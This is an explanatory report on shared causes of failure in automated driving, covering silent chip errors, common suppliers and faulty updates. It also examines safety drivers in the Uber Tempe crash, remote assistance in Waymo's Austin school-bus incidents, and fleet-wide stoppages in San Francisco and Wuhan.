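Sometimes a processor calculates a wrong result without crashing or giving a warning. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reported that Facebook had found hundreds of such processors in its data centres. The errors were repeatable and came from the individual chip, unlike soft errors, which are random bit flips caused by radiation.

Meta (2025) puts silent errors at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors. It gives no time period for either figure, so they show which problem is more common but can't be converted to hourly rates.

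Google's data are more detailed. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) examines chips whose manufacturing defects escaped factory tests.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Defective chips that industry expects over a lifetime | 100 to 500 per million, or fewer |
| Defective chips at Google | About 5,000 per million |
| Chips that cause silent errors | About 1,000 per million |
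| Range across 11 computing platforms | 318 to 1,857 per million |
| Wrong results from a known bad processor (median) | 820 per million hours |
| Wrong results from a known bad AI accelerator in training (median) | 916 per million hours |

An AI accelerator is a chip built for neural network calculations. Both kinds of bad chip typically produced an error about once in 1,100 to 1,200 hours of checking.

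If 4,000 robotaxis had two such chips each and the same defect rate, about eight chips in the fleet would cause silent errors, but the chance that at least one car had two of them would be only about 1 in 250. If both chips in a car come from the same platform, the spread in Google's figures raises that chance by only about a quarter on average. A bad production batch could raise it much more, and this would not show up in platform averages. Car chips may also have different defect rates from data-centre chips, because they face different temperatures and factory tests.

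Silent errors are therefore mostly independent, and comparing the outputs of two computers should catch them. They are more dangerous if the second computer is only a spare that takes over when the first reports a fault, because a silent error produces no report.

The spare may also develop a defect after it has passed its tests. For one widely used Google server, a few days of testing after installation found only 12% of the defective machines, and the company found the rest in service. Meta reports that a device may start failing only after months of use, and runs one set of tests across its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. A backup computer in a car needs regular tests too, because an undetected defect could make it useless when the main computer fails.

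Soft errors in AI accelerators rarely affect two channels at once, because a particle that hits one chip does not disturb another. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) explains that error-correcting codes usually protect memory, leaving the logic and the small circuits that hold single bits most exposed. The study counts a silent error only when the network's answer changes, so the silent-error rate depends on the network as well as the chip.

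Such errors are so rare that researchers use a neutron beam to make them more frequent. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) describes more than 15 hours of tests on one graphics processor, at facilities with 10,000 to 10 million times as many neutrons as at sea level. This is equivalent to at least 17 years of normal exposure. The paper gives only relative rates.

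Public data on car parts are also poor. *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* (Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues, 2023) found that most manufacturers don't publish their test data. One earlier safety analysis of automated vehicles took its radar failure probability from a 1954 publication.

### One chip in six makers' cars

The best-documented case of a shared chip in vehicles concerns airbags. Between 2009 and 2019, six car manufacturers installed airbag control units from the parts maker ZF-TRW that contained the DS84 chip. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 18E-043* (2024) names ST Microelectronics as the chip's maker.

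In some severe crashes, the impact crushed and short-circuited wires, which sent a voltage spike into the airbag control unit. The spike could destroy the unit's chip before the airbags fired. The seat-belt tensioners depended on the same unit, so they could fail too. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) links 8 deaths and 14 injuries to such events, in an investigation that covered 12.3 million vehicles.

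NHTSA found that the chip had too little protection against these spikes. ZF emphasised that the spikes exceeded the vehicle manufacturers' specifications and that the risk depended on the vehicle. Both explanations fit the pattern of failures. Four of the six manufacturers had failures on the road, but other models with the same chip had none. Some control units had diodes or resistors that shielded the chip, and some cars had safer wiring. Fiat Chrysler had seen the failure only in vehicles with sensor wires running across the front.

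A shared chip therefore creates a shared weakness, but the chip's surroundings affect whether it fails. The timing of the DS84 failures also matters for driverless cars, because a collision that disables the main computer may also short-circuit the backup's wiring just when the backup needs to stop the car.

### Operating systems and compilers

An operating system divides a processor's time and memory among programs, and its drivers connect them to the hardware. A hypervisor lets several operating systems share one chip. If a company runs the main and backup software under separate operating systems on the same chip, one operating system can crash without stopping the other, but a hypervisor crash will stop both. Two separate chips can still run the same driver. If a camera sends both chips a malformed image that the driver can't handle, both may crash.

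The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs many of a computer's safety functions. Wang and colleagues list handling memory errors, running the timers that restart a frozen subsystem, and maintaining the barriers that keep a fault in one program from spreading to others. Earlier versions of their checking method covered ordinary programs but not the kernel. The kernel used only about 5% of the computing time, but leaving it out reduced fault detection below 90% for nearly all of one set of embedded programs, which is too low for the car industry's second-lowest safety level.

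In the first attempts to include the kernel, the checker sometimes froze the whole system. The large core was waiting for the small cores to free some space, while a small core was waiting for a resource that the large core had locked. The final design avoids this deadlock and slows the processor by about 2%.

In a 2026 Jeep recall, Transport Canada warned that a single software fault in some Grand Wagoneers could disable both electronic stability control and power brake assistance. The driver could still brake by pressing the pedal harder.

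A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. If two teams use the same compiler, an error in it can put the same fault into both programs. Neural networks pass through a similar tool, which often converts their numbers to a less precise format to make the networks run faster. Suppose the tool converts two networks and sets the range of their distance estimates from sample images in which nothing is more than 50 metres away. Both networks might then report a lorry at 90 metres as being at 50, even if separate teams trained them on separate data. Engineers can look for such errors by comparing each network's outputs before and after conversion on inputs beyond the samples' range.

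A General Motors recall involved a similar fault. ZF's brake-control software went into production with incorrect memory parameters, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V594*. The warning light for a stability-control fault would come on, but could stay off the next time the driver started the car. A driverless car that lost such a warning might set off without a working backup.

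### Updates that break something else

An update can introduce a fault into a part of the car it was not meant to change. In 2025 a Volvo update meant to correct failing rear-view cameras introduced a defect that could leave some hybrid and electric cars without brakes after they had coasted downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds in certain regenerative-braking modes. NHTSA reported one serious incident, captured on video. Volvo recalled 11,469 vehicles on 12 June, and about 1,000 still lacked the new update on 15 July. The defect may have got through testing partly because a short brake test would not reveal it.

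On 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an update for the infotainment system to some plug-in hybrids. Owners then reported sudden losses of power while driving, according to Cars.com's *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), incomplete communication from the unit that connects the car to the outside world could make the hybrid system's control processor restart. This was a cascading failure, and a control processor that ignored incomplete messages would have stopped it. By 14 October, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles, and Jeep's parent company estimated that all of them had the defect.

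A company can reduce this risk by updating the backup computer later than the main one, so that a new defect is in only one of them at first. However, the two versions then have to work together, and the backup keeps any old defects for longer.

### Different suppliers, same parts

A few companies supply much of the equipment for automated driving. Nvidia, Qualcomm and Mobileye sell driving computers or the main chips for them to many carmakers, as do Horizon Robotics and Huawei in China. QNX sells a safety operating system that runs on both Nvidia's and Qualcomm's chips, so a carmaker could buy one computer of each make and still have the same operating system in both.

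Chips from different makers can also contain the same design. NXP and STMicroelectronics both license the Cortex-R52, a core with a lockstep mode, from Arm and sell car chips that contain it. A flaw in that core could affect both companies' chips. In the airbag investigation, NHTSA asked about other suppliers' control units that were based on ZF's design and contained the DS84. A carmaker that looked only at its direct suppliers' names could have missed the connection.

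Carmakers also use the same parts across very different models. Electrek reported that NHTSA widened an investigation into lost brake assistance to cover all General Motors vehicles with the company's eBoost system, including the electric Cadillac Lyriq and the Chevrolet Colorado pickup.

Buying a second computer from another supplier removes some of these shared causes but adds testing. The two suppliers' tools round numbers differently, so the same neural network may detect a faint object on one computer and miss it on the other. The company can reuse its labelled test images, which avoids the largest cost in Gottschalk and colleagues' estimate. But it has to repeat the timing, temperature and fault-handling tests, and test each new software release on both computers. When the two computers disagree, engineers also have to distinguish faults from rounding differences. A backup that only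 has to stop the car needs much less software, so using the second supplier for that computer alone would reduce the extra work.

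## Safety drivers and remote operators as backup

A person shares no chip, operating system or training data with an ADS, so a human backup should differ from it more than any second computer would. Companies use people in two roles. A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test vehicle and takes over if the ADS makes a mistake. A remote agent works in an office and responds to requests for guidance from vehicles that have nobody at the wheel.

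People and machines still share some causes of failure. For example, a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both. *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) argues that the situational factors analysts use to predict human error, such as weather, traffic and information overload, generally apply to an ADS too. An ADS also tends to hand over control in unexpected situations or at the limits of where it may drive, so the person takes over at the hardest moments, with little time to assess them.

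A safety driver's attention also depends on how well the ADS usually drives, because someone who has watched it drive well for months has little reason to expect a mistake.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The ADS was driving, and an operator sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

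The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The ADS reported no sensor fault and first detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
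| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so each change erased the evidence that the woman was crossing the road. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. All 20 sensors fed the same classification and tracking software, so their number did not help.

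At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, it no longer could, and braking hard enough to avoid her would have exceeded Uber's limits of 7 metres per second squared for deceleration and 5 metres per second cubed for the rate at which deceleration could increase. When a hazard required braking beyond these limits, the ADS delayed braking for one second to check that the hazard was real and to give the operator time to take over. The ADS did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking.

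When the one-second delay ended, the ADS still could not avoid the collision within its limits. Uber had designed it to sound an alert in that case and slow down gradually, but not to brake hard if that would only reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

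A rough calculation from the published speeds suggests that even without the one-second delay, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if it had braked within Uber's limits. If braking had also built up as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car crashed one lap later. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, the last time from about 6 seconds until 1 second before impact.

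Darkness does not explain why both the ADS and the operator failed. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same vehicle slowly towards the site could see a colleague in dark clothing from 194 metres away. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start reacting and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

The crash could also have happened without a close link in time between the two failures. If hazards had arisen at times unrelated to the operator's glances, she would still have been looking down for about a third of them. An operator who looks down that often can't reduce collisions by much more than a factor of three, even if her lapses are independent of the automated system's failures.

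### What Uber removed while it relied on the operator

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's setup switched both off whenever the ADS was driving. The companies said this was because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake controller had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

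Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard XC90 also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, an operator to watch the road and a second person mainly to record events on a laptop. It then gave the operator a simpler tablet and removed the second person, which let it run more test vehicles. Someone in the passenger seat could also have noticed a hazard, or noticed if the operator was watching television.

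Uber had a different reason for each decision, but each one increased its reliance on the safety driver, until one distraction was enough to defeat the whole arrangement. Uber delayed the ADS's braking on the assumption that she would take over. Switching off Volvo's automatic braking left her as the main protection against a mistake by the ADS, and removing her colleague took away the person best placed to notice if she stopped watching.

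Uber could have found out how weak this protection was, because every car had a camera facing the operator. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The company then had 254 operators in Tempe alone. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

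After the crash, Uber resolved the technical conflicts that had been its reason for switching off Volvo's emergency braking. It changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting braking commands, so that Volvo's system could stay on. Uber also removed the braking delay, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

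### Why good automation makes monitoring harder

People are poor at watching for rare events. In a 1948 experiment by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, observers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

People also monitor an automated system less closely because it seldom fails, a problem researchers call complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 with a simplified flight simulator. Participants did two tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. They caught about a third when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it rose and fell every ten minutes. People who had only the gauges to watch missed few failures, so the other tasks also contributed to the misses.

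Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to react to an object in its lane. Twenty-one crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but many apparently expected the car to avoid it. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze, like the one Uber installed, would not have detected anything wrong.

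Reaction times depend heavily on whether there is a warning. *Determinants of Take-over Time From Automated Driving* (2019), a review of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with study averages from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet. In most such experiments, the car asks the driver to take over. Nineteen minutes before the Tempe crash, the ADS sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control 3 seconds later. But an ADS that has misjudged a scene may give no alert, and then the person has to notice the mistake first.

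Complacency makes the human's failure rate rise as the machine's falls. Suppose that an ADS makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 trips and the safety driver misses 5% of them. That leaves 50 uncorrected mistakes per million trips. Engineers then improve the ADS to one mistake in 10,000 trips, but the driver now sees so few mistakes that the share missed rises to 30%. Uncorrected mistakes fall only to 30 per million trips, whereas a company that still assumed a 5% miss rate would expect 5.

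This dependence is hard to measure because it develops over weeks or months, and most experiments last an hour or two. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. A second safety driver helps, but may also grow complacent after watching the same uneventful trips.

### How remote assistance works

Remote agents normally become involved only when a vehicle requests help, so they don't have to stay alert while watching an uneventful road. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. As of February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio works only if few cars need help at once, and a city-wide power cut can produce more requests than the agents can handle.

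When the ADS can't confidently interpret something, it sends a question to an agent, who can look at camera feeds and other sensor data, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. The questions are often multiple choice, as Waymo told The Autopian, in *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention When Needed Feels Needlessly Alarmist*. The agent picks an answer, and the ADS decides whether to use it. The ADS resolves most requests before anyone responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*. Agents are therefore left with the scenes that remained difficult.

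The median delay between a Waymo car and a remote agent is about 150 milliseconds each way if the agent is in the United States and 250 if the agent is abroad. A round trip to an overseas agent therefore takes about half a second, plus the time the agent needs to look and decide. A car at 35 mph travels about 8 metres in that half second. Remote agents are therefore too slow to protect against a sudden hazard, such as the pedestrian whom another car threw into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in 2023. The delay matters much less for a car that has already stopped, unless the scene changes while the agent is answering.

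In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote agents. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* lists average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds and a worst case of 500, and notes that no federal standard limits them. Most of the companies let agents advise but not drive, though Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

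The companies also have rules for when a remote agent doesn't answer. The lorry developer Aurora told Markey that its vehicle would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). So the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without an agent, provided it detects that it needs to. According to the same response, Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks.

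The remote agent relies on the ADS to request help, and an ADS that is confident but wrong won't send a request. The two Waymo cars that hit the towed pickup had mispredicted its motion, and nothing in the recall report suggests that either car requested help. Adding another network may not solve this, because Gottschalk and colleagues found that image-reading networks can make the same mistakes even when their confidence is high. The second network therefore can't be relied on to trigger a request either.

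A narrow question from the software can also keep a remote agent from noticing that the software has misread the scene. Suppose an ADS classifies a stopped school bus as a parked lorry and sends the agent a question about whether the left lane is clear enough to pass. The agent looks at the left lane and correctly answers yes, and the car drives past the school bus. A more open question, such as what the vehicle ahead is doing, would give the agent a better chance of catching the mistake, but it would take longer to answer and the answer would be harder for the software to use. The agent also sees the road through the car's own sensors, so a dirty lens or a badly placed camera can mislead both the agent and the software.

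### The school buses in Austin

Waymo's 2025 software defect, described earlier, caused cars yielding to a school bus to drive on too soon. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and continued while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo changed the software so that waiting for the bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. In its recall report, Waymo explained the defect without mentioning remote agents.

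The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses and asked the company to keep its cars off the roads when pupils were being picked up or dropped off. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had complied.

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the new software had reached every affected car, a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent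 replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

In this case the car had correctly stopped, and the agent's mistake made it go. The failure cascaded from the human channel to the machine.

Every company told Markey's office that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice. The office points out that the Austin event casts doubt on this, and the wording of the question suggests why. An ADS can reject a suggested path that would hit something, because it can check the path against its own sensor data. But if it asks a person whether a signal is active, it is asking for the information it would need to reject a wrong answer. It could treat a "No" as too weak a reason to pass a probable school bus and ask a second agent, but this would cause more delays behind buses that had switched off their signals.

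The office also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images, but neither seems likely to be the main explanation. Waymo accepts foreign licences for its overseas staff, but this agent was in Michigan. The bus's stop arms were out before, during and after the exchange, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have changed the right answer. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

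Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the agent answered. People were almost certainly driving them, so human drivers probably make the same mistake often in this situation. A remote agent is a poor check on an error that people commonly make, particularly if the image shows other cars driving past.

This one answer doesn't show how often agents are wrong. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles send requests to agents, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate. The companies could measure the rate by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the real requests. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

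The incidents continued after January, and the NTSB is also investigating one from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's November review of the software remedy is also meant to find out what caused the later incidents. Some of those may have come from agents' answers, which changing the driving software alone would not correct. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, although school buses run much less in summer.

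### When people prevent harm

Crash investigations mostly cover the failures of human backups, because a crash that a safety driver prevents usually leaves no public report. In one partial success from Uber's records, an oncoming vehicle entered a test car's lane, and the operator took control and steered away, hitting a parked car instead.

Safety operators probably succeeded fully as a backup many times. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, which the ADS was not built to expect. The stretch of road where the woman died had no recorded pedestrian injuries in the previous ten years, despite 50,000 trips by Uber's cars. Some encounters presumably ended safely because an operator braked. The ADS may have handled others, since it could predict a crossing if it consistently tracked someone as a pedestrian.

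Before removing safety drivers from its cars, a company can estimate how much they contribute by replaying each takeover in simulation without the driver's intervention. If the simulated car hits something, the driver prevented a crash. The estimate depends on how realistically the simulated road users react.

Remote agents have helped most clearly after something has gone wrong. The NTSB reports that a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. An agent in Novi then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent had time to do this because the car had already stopped.

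## Network, cloud and city-wide failures that stop a whole fleet

A small team of remote agents can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at unrelated times. A power cut, a failed mobile network or a crashed server can, within an hour, leave hundreds of cars needing that team's help with the same problem.

### When requests arrive faster than answers

Suppose that 20 agents look after one city's robotaxis and that each answer takes a minute, so the team can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary evening, 10 requests arrive a minute. If they come at random times, fewer than 1 in 100 has to wait. Then the traffic lights fail and requests triple to 30 a minute. The agents may also need longer for each answer, since a dark, crowded junction is harder to judge.

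| | Ordinary evening | Three times the requests | Three times the requests, slower answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Minutes per answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agents | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Most answers per minute | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Cars waiting after 20 minutes | Almost none | 200 | 400 |
| Wait for the next car | Almost none | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |

With slower answers, the work has grown sixfold, so the company would need at least 60 agents to keep up. About 50 of them would be idle on an ordinary evening.

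The backlog also continues after its cause ends. If requests drop back to 10 a minute and each one again takes a minute to answer, the queue shrinks by only 10 cars a minute, so 400 waiting cars take 40 minutes to clear. The size of the fleet limits the queue, because a waiting car normally adds no new request. But a waiting car can block others, which may then need help too.

### The San Francisco blackout

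On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. About 130,000 customers lost power, according to Smart Cities Dive, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some first asked a remote agent for confirmation and waited at the junction for the answer.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, according to the company's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

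In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco noted, so some accounts were wrong to report 1,500 stalled cars. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

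Even if all of these stops had been at dark signals, which they were not, the cars would have crossed more than three-quarters of the dark signals without a long stop. That rate might be tolerable for one car on an empty street, but across the fleet the stops totaled at least 53 hours.

City agencies described the effects in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The timeline combines their records with Waymo's.

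| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the road |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power; emergency dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
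| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of robotaxis causing problems |

The firefighters' experience shows that a single car could cause a notable problem long before there was a queue, although Waymo's filing reports none in the first hours. The late peak in reports is consistent with a backlog that took time to clear, but it may also reflect the suspension of the service, which left cars on the streets until they could park or return.

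Dispatchers also struggled to reach the people who could have dealt with the stuck cars. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo blamed the surge in assistance requests for the slow answers on the hotline as well. The company should have known that the hotline was weak, because dispatchers had made five calls totaling 38 minutes during an emergency in June 2025 without getting an effective response.

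*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that several outside experts at first thought the cars had probably lost contact with the remote staff, as the blackout had also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo's filing gives the volume of requests as the cause. Most cars eventually drove on, which fits that explanation better than a complete loss of contact, but patchy coverage could have lengthened the delays. Waymo has not published how many requests arrived per minute, how long each took to answer or how many agents were on duty that evening. If all 829 cars had sent one request at the same moment, a team the size of February 2026's would have had about 12 requests per agent, even with every agent working on them.

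Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there have more context and send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people they had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

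The strongest criticism was about planning. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post on the site of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. Clearing such a jam requires moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car as a separate case.

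### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), witnesses and passengers described some cars standing in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

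The police's preliminary finding was a "system failure". They reported no injuries and were still investigating the cause. The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Online videos also showed cars that other vehicles had hit from behind, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

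The doors opened, but getting out was not always safe. A passenger named Lu sat for nearly two hours on the Third Ring Road while lorries sped past on both sides. Calls from the car's emergency system disconnected automatically, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Another passenger's screen showed that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached customer service in seconds. The employee blamed a network fault and suggested getting out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

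That remark is one of the few pieces of evidence that the cars lost their connection. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that unnamed experts also suspected a broken communication link, while an industry source quoted by FintecDaily thought that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check. Some Chinese outlets call the event a cloud failure. If they are right, about 100 cars may have stopped because one server or network link failed and each car followed a sensible rule to stop when it loses contact. But a faulty update or a defect in the cars' own software could look the same from the street. The remedy depends on the cause, because a car that can drive without a connection would keep going after a server or link failure but would still be vulnerable to a faulty update or software defect.

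Baidu had not published a cause by 5 September, according to FintecDaily, although a city transport official had promised on 2 April that the authorities would release their findings. Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan the day after the failure. In early August it resumed service in three districts away from the busiest central streets. Users in one of these districts could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

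The failure also affected other companies. In April, Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that China had suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped operators from adding vehicles to their fleets. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that the country was granting authorisations again by late July. No cause has been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other fleets had the same weakness.

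### Why stopping together is a hazard

Regulators define the minimal risk condition for one vehicle at a time. When one car's driving system can't handle a situation on a city street, stopping is usually a good choice, because traffic can go around the car and a crew can retrieve it. Both depend on most other roads being clear.

Side streets provide redundancy for a road network. Suppose an ambulance's route passes ten junctions and a detour passes ten others. If stopped cars block 1 junction in 1,000 at random, the route is blocked about 1% of the time, and both the route and the detour are blocked about once in 10,000 trips. If stopped cars block 1 junction in 10, the route is blocked 65% of the time and both are blocked 42% of the time. A hundredfold increase in blocked junctions therefore makes it more than 4,000 times as likely that both are blocked. Recovery crews have to use the same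 streets, so blocked junctions can delay them too.

Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard. If a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably place it at level 3 of the SAE scale, where the system still relies on a person, rather than at level 4. A stricter definition would help even when only one car stops, but it would not limit how many cars may stop in one district at the same time.

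A fleet can also stop without any fault in its software or network. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo cars sat in heavy traffic after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026 until some apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road. Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to get through the jam and clear them. The traffic was the shared cause because it drained many batteries during the same few hours, and each dead car then made the jam worse for those still running. Neither backup power for the steering and brakes nor a remote agent's advice can move a car whose main battery is empty.

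### Keeping a fleet from stopping at once

The most direct remedy is to let cars handle foreseeable situations without a connection. A car that can cross a junction on its own when the traffic lights are out does not add to the queue for remote assistance, and a car that loses contact on an expressway should be able to leave it before stopping. A second mobile operator is a weaker protection, since one power cut can disable both operators' masts.

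Removing confirmations also removes an agent's chance to catch a mistake, such as when low sun hides a working red light and the car classifies the signal as dead. Waymo's blackout marking indicates that signals in an area may be dead, which should help the car decide correctly in a real outage. But if the marked area is too large, every car at its edge gets the same wrong information. The company therefore needs to draw the boundaries accurately and remove the mark quickly when the power returns.

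Staggering the fleet's response spreads the load. During the blackout, Waymo returned its cars to the depots in waves so that they would not all be driving at once. After a server failure, cars could reconnect at slightly different times to avoid overloading the server again. Agents can also answer the most disruptive cars first. In the worst case in the queue example, 400 cars are waiting for 20 agents. If 20 of those cars block junctions, the agents can deal with them in two minutes, while the last of the 400 would wait 40 minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo has created such a triage system.

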